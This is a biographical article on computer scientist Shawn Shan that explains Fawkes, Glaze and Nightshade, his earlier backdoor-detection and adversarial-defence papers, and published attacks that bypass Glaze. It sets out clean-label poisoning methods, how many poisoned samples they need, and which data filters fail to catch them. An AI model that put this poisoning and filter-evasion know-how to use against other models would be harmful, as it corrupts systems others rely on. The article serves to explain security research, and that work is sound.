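# Shawn Shan, computer scientist and co-creator of Glaze and Nightshade

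## Education, early security research, awards and present post

Shawn Shan is a computer scientist who builds software that helps people stop AI developers from using their pictures without consent. He wrote the algorithm behind Glaze, a program that hides an artist's style from image generators, and led the work on Nightshade, which corrupts models trained on scraped images. By March 2025, users had downloaded Glaze more than 5 million times and Nightshade more than 2 million times, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025).

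Shan did this work as a student at the University of Chicago, in the Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data Lab (SAND Lab), which professors Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng lead. He is now an assistant professor of computer science at Dartmouth College. His field is adversarial machine learning, the study of how someone can alter a model's inputs or training data to make it go wrong, and how to prevent this. Researchers in the field have usually treated the person who makes these changes as the attacker and the model's owner as the victim, and Shan did the same in several early papers. From 2020 he also used the attacker's methods to protect people from models.

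### Chicago, 2017 to 2025

Zhao and Zheng moved to Chicago from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2017. That year Shan, an undergraduate, heard Zhao lecture on drones, 3D and AI, and emailed him to ask if they could work together. Undergraduates usually struggle to get into such labs, but Zhao had just arrived and had not yet filled his. Shan told Chicago magazine that he "all but stopped going to classes" after joining.

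He began publishing soon afterwards, and an online index of computer science authors lists at least 23 of his papers from 2018 to 2024. Two of the earliest, from 2018 and 2019, were privacy research on how people react to web tracking and to the inferences companies draw from it. In his final undergraduate year he started building Fawkes, a tool that protects photographs of faces from facial recognition, according to the University of Chicago's account when he won an award in 2024.

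Shan earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at the University of Chicago and stayed for the doctorate, with Zhao and Zheng as joint advisers. He spent two summers as a software engineer at Meta, according to the profile he wrote for the university in the fourth year of his doctorate.

Shan began graduate study in 2020. In his dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), he recalls sharing the enthusiasm for AI of that time and expecting the technology to advance medicine, education and robotics. He changed his mind because of the arrival in 2022 of models that could produce art and writing at close to human level, and the harm he saw them do to artists. An illustrator wrote to the lab that year to ask whether Fawkes could protect her work. It could not, and Glaze grew out of the conversations that followed. Shan took a course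 in twentieth-century art history to understand the field he was now working in.

He submitted the dissertation in August 2025 under his full name, Sixiong Shan. It has a chapter each on Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade. His papers on defending models have no chapter of their own, although they use techniques closely related to those in the three tools.

### The basic concepts

The simplest model in this work is a classifier, *f*<sub>θ</sub>, which takes an image *x* and returns a label from a fixed list, such as the names of a thousand people. Developers train it on small batches of labeled images, adjusting its parameters *θ* to reduce a loss, ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*), which grows as the model's answers get further from the correct labels *y*.

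A model's earlier layers convert an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer picks a label from that list alone. Each list is a point in the model's **feature space**. Two photographs of the same cat, one in sunlight and one in shade, differ in almost every pixel, but a good model gives them similar features, so they lie close together in feature space. A photograph of a chair lies far from both. Shan's work relies on the fact that people don't compare pictures this way, so two images can look identical to a person and still lie far apart in a model's feature space.

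A **perturbation** is a change to an image's pixels, usually too faint to notice. One pixel might become slightly redder and its neighbour slightly darker. Random changes of this size rarely matter, so the person making the perturbation computes which changes will move the image furthest in feature space, or towards a chosen point, while staying within a perturbation budget, the limit on how visible the changes may be.

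In an **evasion attack**, someone alters an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it. Shan writes the aim as finding a small *ε* such that *F*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + *ε*) ≠ *F*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), which means the model labels the altered image differently even though it means the same thing to a person. For example, a faint pattern over a picture of a stop sign might lead a car's model to label it as a speed limit. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. An attacker who has a copy of the model (the "white-box" case) can calculate *ε* from the model's gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the output. Without a copy (the "black-box" case), the attacker can train a substitute model and attack that, or query the real one many times and use its outputs to find which changes help.

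A **poisoning attack** happens earlier, in the training data. Someone who adds photographs of dogs labeled "cat" to a training set will teach the model something false, though a person checking the data could spot the wrong labels. Clean-label poisoning is harder to catch because a picture of a dog is still labeled "dog" and only its features are wrong. Attackers can also use poison to plant a backdoor. The model then works normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small yellow square in one corner, which makes it return the label the attacker chose.

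A **text-to-image model** produces a picture from a written prompt such as "a lighthouse at dusk". The ones Shan studied are mostly diffusion models. During training, the developer adds noise to captioned images step by step, and the model learns to remove it with the caption as a guide. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that anyone can download, does this in a compressed feature space rather than on pixels. An encoder Φ turns a training image *x* into features Φ(*x*). Given the caption *s*, a generator *G* learns to produce features *G*(*s*) that match Φ(*x*), and a decoder turns features back into a picture. Because training ties words to features, anyone who can shift the features of the training images can change what the model produces when a user types the matching words.

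Getting altered images into training data is not difficult, because an image posted on the open web may end up in a public dataset. LAION, a public dataset that developers have used to train image generators, holds more than 5 billion image links with accompanying text, gathered from 3 billion web pages with little filtering.

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 from scratch took more than 150,000 hours of graphics-chip time. Shan reports that someone can fine-tune such a model to imitate an artist with as few as 20 of the artist's works, typically in under 20 minutes on a low-end chip. A person could collect 20 paintings from an illustrator's website, fine-tune a model on them, and then generate any number of new scenes in that illustrator's style. Developers also use fine-tuning to update their own products,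 such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which are fine-tuned versions of earlier releases. Newly posted images can therefore still affect an existing model.

### Defending models, 2019 to 2022

Shan's first work in this area was about finding backdoors. *Neural Cleanse*, published in May 2019 while he was an undergraduate, lists him third of seven authors, according to SciSpace's *Shawn Shan*. For each label, the method finds the smallest pattern that would make the model assign that label to all other images. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, someone has probably planted a trigger for it. The owner can then filter out inputs that contain the trigger, or remove the backdoor by pruning the neurons that respond to it or retraining the model to ignore it.

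The next project used a backdoor to defend the model. Shan was first author of a paper on "honeypots", published at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in 2020 after a 2019 preprint listed in *Shawn Shan* under the name "concealed trapdoors". A honeypot is a decoy that tempts intruders into revealing themselves. Here the owner trains a deliberate weakness into the model, a hidden pattern that pushes any image towards a given label. An attacker's algorithm, searching for a small change that will alter the model's output, tends to find this pattern. The resulting image produces a characteristic set of activations inside the model, which the owner knows in advance and can check for. In the team's experiments the method detected adversarial examples from the leading attacks of the time with high accuracy and had little effect on the model's performance on ordinary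 images.

Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher with a record of breaking such defences, published a partial break of this one in 2020, using adversarial examples that the basic version failed to detect. The team amended the design in response. Defences of the period were often broken, and Shan writes in his dissertation that many defences against evasion reduce a model's accuracy or fail once attackers adapt to them.

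Three further papers followed in 2022, each aimed at a different stage of an attack.

*Blacklight*, on which Shan was second author after Huiying Li, dealt with attackers who have no copy of the model and must query it repeatedly. Such an attacker typically sends thousands of images that differ only slightly, which ordinary users have little reason to do. Blacklight keeps a compact fingerprint of each incoming image and flags new ones whose fingerprints overlap too much with earlier ones. Comparing fingerprints takes much less computation than comparing images, so the check is practical even for a service with a great many users. In tests, it detected the attacks, often within a handful of queries, and kept them from succeeding by rejecting the flagged images. Because it compares images regardless of account, an attacker gains little by spreading the queries over many accounts.

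Shan was first author of *Poison Forensics*, which he wrote with Arjun Nitin Bhagoji, Zheng and Zhao. It addresses what to do when prevention has failed and a poisoned model already in use has made a damaging mistake. The system traces that one mistake back to the training data that caused it. It groups the training examples into clusters, tests whether the mistake depends on each one, discards those that did not contribute and repeats the process on the rest. The team tested it against backdoors and clean-label poison in image recognition and malware detection. It identified nearly all of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged few harmless ones.

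*Post-breach Recovery*, the last paper in the group and again with Shan as first author, addresses what an owner should do after someone steals a model. A thief with a copy can use white-box methods, the most powerful kind of attack, and retraining the model offers limited protection because adversarial examples made on one version often work on the next. The team trained each replacement with additional hidden data, so that its boundaries between labels differ slightly from those of the stolen version. An adversarial example made on the stolen copy fits that copy too closely, and a filter can detect the difference in how the two versions respond to it. In experiments, this method let an owner recover from several successive thefts.

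These papers all protected whoever ran the model, and they dealt with classifiers rather than image generators. The honeypot paper had already used a planted flaw for protection, which is roughly what Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade do for people whose images are in the training data. A method much like the one in *Poison Forensics* could in principle help a company that suspected Nightshade had poisoned its image generator. The method would not carry over directly, because a generator has no single wrong label to start from and its training set may run to billions of images. Shan judged in 2025 that defences against poisoning "remain limited", and that developers find generative models hard to clean after training.

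### Awards

Shan received his personal honours after Glaze came out. Forbes named him to its 2024 "30 Under 30" list along with two other doctoral students from his department, as the University of Chicago reported in November 2023. In September 2024 MIT Technology Review included him in its annual "35 Innovators Under 35" and named him Innovator of the Year, an award it had created the year before. Zheng had been on the magazine's list in 2005 and Zhao in 2006. The award entry, MIT Technology Review's *Shawn Shan* (2024), credits him with coding the algorithm behind Glaze and describes Nightshade as the work of Shan and his team.

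Other prizes went to the Glaze paper, written by Shan, Jenna Cryan, Emily Wenger, Zheng (who publishes as Haitao Zheng), Rana Hanocka and Zhao. They presented it in August 2023 at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main academic conferences on computer security, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award and the 2023 Internet Defense Prize, according to the University of Chicago's website for the project. The page also lists a Chicago Innovation Award and a special mention in TIME magazine's Best Inventions of 2023. Shan's university profile includes the Internet Defense Prize among his honours. He was the paper's first author and shares the prize with his five co-authors.

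The Concept Art Association, an organisation for artists who design for film and games, gave its Community Impact Award to SAND Lab as a whole for Glaze and Nightshade. Zhao collected the trophy in California in autumn 2024. According to the Polsky Center's *UChicago Researchers Honored with Prestigious Innovation Awards*, Zhao was also on that year's TIME100 AI list for his part in the two tools; the list did not include Shan.

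### Dartmouth

Shan joined Dartmouth in the 2026–27 academic year, about a year after he completed his dissertation. Dartmouth announced his appointment in June as one of 14 for the coming year (*School of Arts and Sciences to Welcome New Faculty*, 2026) and pictured him among the arrivals in September (*School of Arts and Sciences Welcomes New Faculty*, 2026). Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting manipulated images, joined the computer science department as a full professor in the same intake.

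Dartmouth's directory entry, *Shawn Shan*, lists his post and his three Chicago degrees but no courses or publications. His most specific statements about future research date from 2024, when he was still a student. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to build tools to help regulators audit AI models and enforce the law, and to adapt Glaze and Nightshade for industries such as music, games and journalism. That autumn, the University of Chicago reported that he also planned systems that would let data owners share their data securely with AI developers and license it on fair terms.

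## Cloaking: how Fawkes hides faces and Glaze hides artistic style

Fawkes and Glaze both alter pictures before their owners post them. The alteration, called a **cloak**, moves an image a long way in a model's feature space. A model later trained on cloaked images learns false features, so a cloak is a kind of clean-label poison.

To compute a cloak, the software needs the image *x*, a feature extractor Φ (the part of a model that turns images into features) and a target image *t* whose features are far from those of *x*. It then searches for the change *δ* that solves:

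min<sub>δ</sub> Dist(Φ(*x* + *δ*), Φ(*t*)), subject to |*δ*| < *p*

Dist is the distance between two points in feature space, |*δ*| measures how different the altered image looks to a person, and *p* is the perturbation budget. The software adjusts the pixels slightly, checks whether the features have moved closer to the target's, and repeats this 1,000 times in Fawkes or 500 times in Glaze. A larger budget lets the features move further but makes the changes easier to see.

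Shan describes a simpler version that has no target and pushes the features as far as possible from where they started. Adding a target makes the search faster and keeps the software from producing extreme features that a model's owner could easily spot. In Fawkes the target is a photograph of another person, and in Glaze it is a copy of the same artwork in a different style.

### Fawkes

Fawkes is meant to stop a "tracker", someone who scrapes photos from the web to build a facial recognition model. The team's main example was Clearview AI, a company that had collected more than 3 billion photos without telling the people in them.

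The user runs Fawkes on their own computer. It takes random candidates from a public collection of faces and picks as its target the person least like the user in feature space. In the team's illustration, the user is the actress Gwyneth Paltrow and the target is the actor Patrick Dempsey. If a tracker trains a model on Paltrow's cloaked photos, the model links her name to features close to Dempsey's. When a street camera later photographs her, her real features are far from the ones the model learned for her, so the model identifies her as whoever has the closest features, usually a third person.

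This works even if Dempsey is not in the tracker's model, but the model must include other people she can be mistaken for. In one test, cloaking succeeded 68% of the time when the model covered only two people and more than 99% of the time when it covered more than six.

Users will rarely know which feature extractor a tracker uses. Cloaks made with one extractor changed the features much less in another, so the team made new cloaks with extractors they had trained to be less sensitive to small changes. A change that fools one of these "robust" extractors tends to fool others. The new cloaks gave at least 95% protection in every combination of extractors the team tried.

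They then tested three commercial services with 82 photographs of one author. They uploaded 50 as training images and checked whether each service could recognise the author in the other 32, which were uncloaked. The table shows the share of those 32 that each service failed to match.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
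| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The robust cloaks worked every time, though on only one person's face and on the services as they were in 2020.

Uncloaked photos are a more serious problem, since friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of people. Protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the tracker's photos of a user were uncloaked. To counter this, the team proposed that the user open a second account under a different name and fill it with pictures of someone else or computer-generated faces. Fawkes alters these images to have the user's real features, so a tracker who scrapes both accounts has two names for the same part of feature space.

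If the user knew the tracker's extractor, a second, decoy account kept protection above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's photos were uncloaked. When the user had to prepare for four possible extractors, the figure was 65%. Running a decoy account is also a burden for someone who only wants to share photos.

Fawkes had nearly one million downloads by the time Glaze appeared, according to UChicago Computer Science's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*.

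### The town hall

Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy artist, wrote the email that led to Glaze. She had found Fawkes while looking for ways to protect the photos of herself on her website. After learning that it would not work for her art, she told the researchers about an online town hall on generative AI the Concept Art Association was organising. Shan put the event on Zhao's calendar, according to Chicago magazine.

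The painter Karla Ortiz hosted the meeting. Greg Rutkowski, who has illustrated for *Magic: The Gathering* and *Dungeons & Dragons*, told the audience he had searched for his own name and found AI-generated copies of his style. People used his name in prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator, up to 150,000 times a month, according to University of Chicago Magazine. Zheng listened while cooking dinner and later recalled her shock in UChicago News' *Fighting back against AI piracy*.

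When Ortiz opened the floor to questions, Zhao spoke first. He suggested a tool that would turn art into digital junk when someone scraped it, or one that would track how much each artist's work had contributed to a model so that the artist could share the profits. Ortiz wanted something more mischievous, and said that if anyone used her name as a prompt, "bananas would come out."

The town hall most likely took place in November 2022, though accounts conflict. Chicago magazine reports that Shan added the event to the calendar in June 2022, but also places Glaze's release in March 2023 "just four months after the town hall", which would mean November. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) write in *Glaze* that artists first contacted them in September 2022, and the slides Shan and colleagues presented with the paper appear to put the town hall in November. The description of *The End of Art*,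 a video the illustrator Steven Zapata (2022) uploaded on 17 October 2022, mentions the association's "recent AI town hall". This points to an earlier date, but Zapata could have added the line later or meant a different meeting.

Shan then coded the algorithm. Ortiz gave the team her whole catalogue to test it on, and other artists told the team how much visible change they would accept. Ortiz's painting *Musa Victoriosa* was the first publicly released work protected by Glaze. By then she was also suing Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies over their use of artists' work.

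### From faces to styles

Fawkes could not protect art because image generators need much more information than facial recognition models do. The features in a facial recognition model mostly describe identity, since the model only has to tell people apart. A generator has to rebuild the whole picture, so its features also record the objects, their positions, the colours and the style. Fawkes tries to shift all of these at once, so the limited change it can make to an image is used up on details such as where a tree stands. Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes failed to prevent mimicry even when they made the cloaks highly visible.

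They needed to change only the style, but nobody has a mathematical definition of style. Impressionism may depend more on colour and cubism more on shape, and one artist's style can look different from picture to picture. They got around this with **style transfer**, an existing technique that redraws an image in another style and keeps its content. If Ω(*x*, *T*) is the artwork *x* redrawn in style *T*, Glaze uses that copy as its target:

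min<sub>δ</sub> Dist(Φ(*x* + *δ*), Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*))), subject to |*δ*| < *p*

Chicago magazine illustrates the result with Claude Monet's *Stormy Sea at Étretat*, an impressionist painting that a model treats as cubist after Glaze has altered it. Glaze first makes a cubist version of the painting, with the same sea and cliffs, then alters the original until its features resemble those of the cubist version.

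Suppose a model described each picture with only two numbers, one for subject and one for style, where a style of 0.1 is impressionist and 0.9 is cubist. The Monet might be (0.6, 0.1) and its cubist copy (0.6, 0.9). The subject numbers already match, so changing the Monet's would only increase its distance from the copy, and Glaze uses the whole budget to change style. If the cloak moves the painting to (0.6, 0.7), the model treats it as mostly cubist, while a visitor to the website still sees a Monet. Real features do not separate subject from style this neatly, so Glaze needs the copy to determine how to change them.

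A mimic who fine-tunes a model on many such pictures will train it to associate the artist with a style close to cubism. Glaze chooses the target style at random from styles moderately different from the artist's own. It works best if the artist uses the same target for every picture.

### Testing Glaze with artists

The team believed that only artists could judge whether someone had copied a style, so they recruited artists through professional networks. In the first survey, 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, gave their views on AI art. After seeing a model's imitations of 23 artists, 77% called the imitations successful or very successful. Of those who posted work online, 53% had already started posting less or taken work down, or expected to. Many objected less to AI art itself than to companies scraping their work without permission or payment.

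To test Glaze, the team fine-tuned models on the work of four living artists and 195 historical ones. Artists then compared imitations with originals for 13 of those 199 and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The artist-rated score is the share of raters who called the protection "successful" or "very successful". The team also used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify each imitation by genre. The software score is the share of imitations for which CLIP's top three genres did not include the artist's real one.

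They repeated the test on Scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a model on images a customer uploads. They did not know what model or method the service used.

| Model and artists imitated | Artists' rating without Glaze | Artists' rating with Glaze | Software score without Glaze | Software score with Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, living artists | 4.6% | 94.3% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
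| Stable Diffusion, historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| Scenario.gg, living artists | 6.2% | 92.5% | 3.8% | 94.2% |
| Scenario.gg, historical artists | 7.2% | 92.1% | 3.3% | 93.9% |

Artists who hoped Glaze would work may have scored it generously, but their low scores for unprotected art show that they did not give everything high scores. The software score is weaker evidence because CLIP can detect a change from impressionism to cubism but not a smaller change of style, and it cannot detect when an imitation is bad.

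The scores in the table are for a budget of 0.05. At that level, more than 92% of artists said they would be willing to post the altered picture on their own website. Nearly a third would accept a budget of 0.2, which leaves obvious marks. Many already posted low-resolution or watermarked images to discourage copying. A reviewer who tried the software on several Monets found the changes "pretty subtle" even at the strongest setting, but thought it would help photographs little because their styles are less distinctive (Tom's Hardware's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations*).

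Glaze also worked much better than Fawkes when some images were unprotected. When only a quarter of the artist's works in the training set had cloaks, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time. Shan and colleagues attribute this to generators' ability to blend styles, which means that even a small shift in style shows up in the picture and may spoil the imitation. A facial recognition model outputs a single name, so a weak cloak may not change the result.

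Shan and his co-authors admitted two main limits of Glaze. Established artists have years of unprotected work online, and a mimic can train a model on that work alone. Future methods might also defeat the cloaks and expose art that artists had thought was safe. The Glaze Project repeats the second warning on its website, calling Glaze "not a panacea". It also says the tool is designed to counter fine-tuning on an individual artist's work and is less effective, or ineffective, against some other kinds of imitation.

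Glaze had been downloaded about 740,000 times by June 2023, a million times by that July, and 5 million times by March 2025. Download counts do not measure how many people use the program regularly. Glaze took an average of 1.2 minutes to protect one picture on a graphics chip and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor, so the team also built WebGlaze, a web version for artists without powerful computers.

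### The first-mover objection

Critics of cloaking argue that the artist always has to move first. Once a picture is online, a mimic can save it and try every method of defeating the cloak, including ones that researchers invent years later, and only one has to work. The artist can replace the picture with a better-protected version but cannot recall the copies people have already saved.

Evani Radiya-Dixit, Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr made this argument about Fawkes in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (2021). They showed that a tracker who prepares a model for cloaked photos can recognise people despite the cloaks. Shan accepts in his dissertation that their method defeats both Fawkes and LowKey, a similar tool from another group.

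The Glaze team tried a version of the same method on their own tool. Artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time, largely because the method damaged the quality of the imitations. Another group then published an attack called IMPRESS. Shan and three colleagues replied in 2023 that its developers had relied on software scores instead of human judges, and that the attack worked poorly on living artists' work.

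The next study, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024), addressed both complaints. Carlini and Tramèr were again co-authors. The team tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, using 18 protected pictures from each of five historical and five contemporary artists. They tried four ways of getting around the protection, mostly with ordinary tools anyone could obtain.

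For each artist, the researchers generated pictures from ten prompts using a model trained on the artist's protected work. Five paid online workers compared each picture with one from a model trained on the unprotected work, and chose the better picture or the closer match in style. The workers should choose the picture from the protected work about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

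For Glaze, they chose it 30% of the time even when the researchers did not try to get around the protection and only used a different standard fine-tuning program. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results implied a rate of at most 10%. Their best single method had a median score above 40% against each of the three tools, and worked about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%). When they picked the best of the four results for each prompt, the imitations were as good as those from unprotected art for most of the artists using Glaze. This comparison somewhat favours the mimic, who gets four attempts against one, but a real mimic could also make four attempts and pick the best.

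The study was small, and its judges were not artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools, though a few agreed that the imitations of their own work succeeded. The researchers argue that ordinary viewers' opinions still matter because those viewers are potential customers. Protection also varied widely between artists, and artists cannot check how well it works for them. The success rates of over 90% from 2023 are therefore not a reliable measure of how well Glaze protects against a determined mimic.

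The researchers tested version 1.1.1 of Glaze. Version 2.0 came out after they finished the user study, and they found that it did not stop their methods either. They told the Glaze team about their results before publishing, and the team responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study. The update does not protect pictures that artists had already posted with earlier versions.

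How much this matters depends on the artist. More than 40% of the surveyed artists who already had work online expected new pictures to make up over a fifth of their online work within a year. Over 81% said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less worried about people copying their old work. A new version of Glaze can help these artists, but it offers little to someone with a settled style and hundreds of old pictures online. Hönig and colleagues think the greater danger is that artists who trust the tool will post work they would otherwise have kept private.

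Shan and others in the lab extended the approach to video in *Disrupting Style Mimicry Attacks on Video Imagery* (2024), whose first author was Josephine Passananti. Hönig and colleagues expect video protection to have the same weakness. LightShed, a 2025 attack, mainly targeted Nightshade.

Demand for Glaze rose even as researchers said it was easy to bypass. WebGlaze was invitation-only, and requests came in faster than the lab could approve them. Zhao said that even if his team did nothing else, "we probably still won't keep up", according to Kowatek's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what's next*.

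## Poisoning: how Nightshade corrupts models trained on scraped images

Glaze works against someone who fine-tunes a model on 10 or 20 pictures by one artist, but it does little about companies that train general models on hundreds of millions of scraped images. Shan's team built Nightshade for the second case. Artists use it to post pictures that look normal but teach a model something false about their subject, for instance that dogs look like cats. If enough of these pictures end up in the training data, anyone who asks the model for a dog may get a cat.

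Poisoned pictures will be a small minority in a scraped dataset, so each needs a much stronger effect than a Glaze cloak has. When the team tried to corrupt one concept using Glaze's method, they needed about 800 pictures, compared with about 100 using Nightshade. The researchers advise artists to use Glaze on everything they post and describe Nightshade as optional, according to MediaNama (2024).

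### Why a few pictures can be enough

Researchers had generally assumed that image generators were trained on too much data to poison. With classifiers, an attacker typically had to supply more than 5% of the training data to plant a backdoor, and 20% to make the model generally unreliable. For a generator trained on 600 million images, even 1% would mean 6 million images.

Shan, Ding and colleagues argued in *Nightshade* (2023) that the dataset's total size matters less than the number of pictures of the thing an attacker wants to corrupt. They use the term **concept sparsity** for the shortage of examples of any single concept. To measure it, they counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION with 600 million images. "Dog" appears in the captions of about 0.1% of the images, or 600,000, and "alien" in 0.0087%, or about 52,000. More than 92% of the nouns had fewer than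 240,000 pictures each. Counting related words, such as "puppy" and "wolf" for "dog", raises the totals, but over 92% of concepts still each account for less than 0.2% of the images.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, an earlier 2023 paper by another group, describes a simulated attack on images hosted at web addresses that anyone could have bought for $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model that matches images with text misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. This goal is easier than Nightshade's because the model has to be wrong about only one picture, rather than a whole subject such as dogs.

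An attacker needs more poisoned images when the training data contains more clean images of a concept. In a model the team trained from scratch, the number needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean images, up to the largest test, where 100,000 clean images took roughly 2,000 poisoned ones. If that ratio held, corrupting "dog" in a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic would take at least 12,000. The figure of 100 comes from a smaller model and from updates to existing ones.

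### How a picture of a dog teaches a model "cat"

The simplest way to poison a model's concept of "dog" is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In the team's tests, a thousand of these mismatched pairs corrupted a concept more than 90% of the time. But people can spot the wrong captions, and so can software that checks whether captions and pictures match.

Nightshade is a clean-label attack, so it uses real pictures of dogs with truthful captions. The software selects pictures whose captions are mainly about a dog. It then asks an image generator for "a photo of a cat" and uses the results as targets, which the team calls anchor images. It alters each dog picture within a perturbation budget until its features resemble those of a cat. The calculation is the same as in Glaze, except that the target is a generated cat instead of a restyled artwork. A person still sees a correctly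 captioned dog, but the model in training receives the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

The poisoned samples are powerful because they are so alike. Ordinary dog pictures vary widely. One might show a spaniel in snow and another a greyhound asleep on a sofa, and the captions may barely mention the dogs. Each picture adjusts the model's parameters in a slightly different direction, so the adjustments partly cancel out. The poisoned pictures all adjust the parameters towards the same kind of image, a cat as the generator typically draws one.

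### Results for "dog" and its neighbours

The team trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images. They also updated three existing models from 2022 and 2023, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, each with 100,000 new images plus the poisoned ones. They targeted 121 concepts, made up of 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles.

To score an attack, the team generated 1,000 pictures of the poisoned concept and had CLIP label them. The success rate is the share that CLIP labelled as something else. If the poisoned concept is "dog", a picture of a cat counts as a success, but so does any other picture that CLIP doesn't label as a dog. Clean models score up to 8% because they sometimes generate the wrong picture too.

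The next table gives the success rates in Shan's dissertation for Stable Diffusion XL, averaged over many poisoned concepts. The examples show where some words related to "dog" fall. Distance is measured between words in the model's text features, and a small distance means two words have similar meanings.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Example | 100 poisoned samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
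|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | dog | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | puppy | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | husky | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | wolf | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | most other words | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 200 poisoned samples, the attack succeeds 96% of the time on the target concept and 94% on the most closely related ones, so a user can't avoid the poison by typing "puppy" instead of "dog". Shan calls this spread to related concepts **bleed-through**. The rate for distant words is 5%, no higher than the error rate of a clean model, so the poison doesn't affect them.

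Bleed-through also affects prompts that are related to the poisoned concept but don't use similar words. After the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model failed on "a dragon" and on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist. It could still draw a chair or imitate Van Gogh.

Picture quality drops before the model produces only cats. With 50 poisoned samples, the pictures that CLIP still accepted as correct were often malformed, including a dog with six legs, and people rated only 20% of them usable.

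The test conditions help explain why so few samples were enough. If dogs are as common in the 100,000 new images as in LAION-Aesthetic, the update contains only about 100 clean pictures of dogs, and 200 poisoned samples would outnumber them two to one. The model's original training data, however, already included many pictures of dogs. A company that updates its model on millions of images would probably need more poisoned samples to get the same effect.

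A poisoned model is slow to unlearn the false association. The team poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples and then trained it further on 200,000 clean images, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

Artists will rarely know which model a company is training, so the team also made poison with one model and tested it on the others. With 200 samples, success rates ranged from 72% to 90%, compared with 87% to 96% when the two models were the same. Poison made with Stable Diffusion XL worked best on other models. More elaborate prompts, such as "a blue dog" or "back view of a dog", made almost no difference to the success rate.

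### Damage to the whole model

Different artists will poison different subjects, and their attacks can work on the same model at once. The team poisoned one model so that "dog" produced cats and "fantasy art" produced impressionism. When they asked it for a dog in a fantasy art style, it drew a cat in something like an impressionist style.

Poisoning enough concepts makes the model worse at everything. The team chose concepts at random, added 100 poisoned samples for each, and measured Stable Diffusion XL's overall performance. In the table below, the alignment score measures how well pictures match their prompts (higher is better), and FID is a standard measure of image quality (lower is better).

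| Model | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017 | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, the model did worse than a generator from 2017. With 500, its output was close to random noise, even for prompts nobody had targeted, such as "a person" or "a seashell". Shan hypothesizes that generators first generate coarse features, such as "a medium-sized animal", and then add detail. Many concepts share these coarse features, so poisoning enough concepts would damage the rest. He left a fuller explanation to later work.

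This experiment used far more poison than the "dog" one. Poisoning 250 concepts takes 25,000 samples, and poisoning 500 takes 50,000. If the team again used 100,000 clean images, poison made up a fifth of the training data for 250 concepts and a third for 500. The model they trained from scratch on a million images needed 500 poisoned concepts to degrade as badly as Stable Diffusion XL did with 250, so about 5% of its data was poison. Small amounts of poison can corrupt a single concept, but the experiment doesn't show that a few thousand pictures could ruin a large commercial generator.

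### Filters the team tested

A developer could try to remove poisoned samples before training. To test how well this works, the team added 300 poisoned samples per concept and tried several filters. Three of the filters scored individual images, and the team set those three so that they also discarded 10% of the clean images.

One filter removed images that produced unusually large errors in a clean model. It caught 47% of the poison, but the remaining 159 samples were enough to keep the attack's success rate from falling by even 5%. Another filter removed pairs whose caption and picture matched poorly. It had caught 89% of the poison in the simple attack, where pictures of cats had captions about dogs, but only 47% of Nightshade's. The software that checks captions uses different image features from a generator, and it still mostly matches the altered picture to "dog". A search for images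 with unusual effects on the model's parameters found less than 32% of the poison.

Developers could also watch for a sudden rise in pictures of one concept, but these numbers vary anyway. When the team drew two random samples of 500,000 images from LAION, about a fifth of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30%. Nightshade's poisoned images usually caused a smaller change than that.

Replacing every caption with a machine-written one also did little, lowering the attack's success rate by less than 6%. The captioning model usually described a poisoned dog picture as a dog, which is the label the poison needs. New captions would neutralise the poison only if the captioning model, like the generator, mistook the dog for a cat.

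Shan acknowledges that a developer could build a caption checker specifically to catch Nightshade, and that a better captioning model might also work, but he leaves both to future research.

### From the paper to the app

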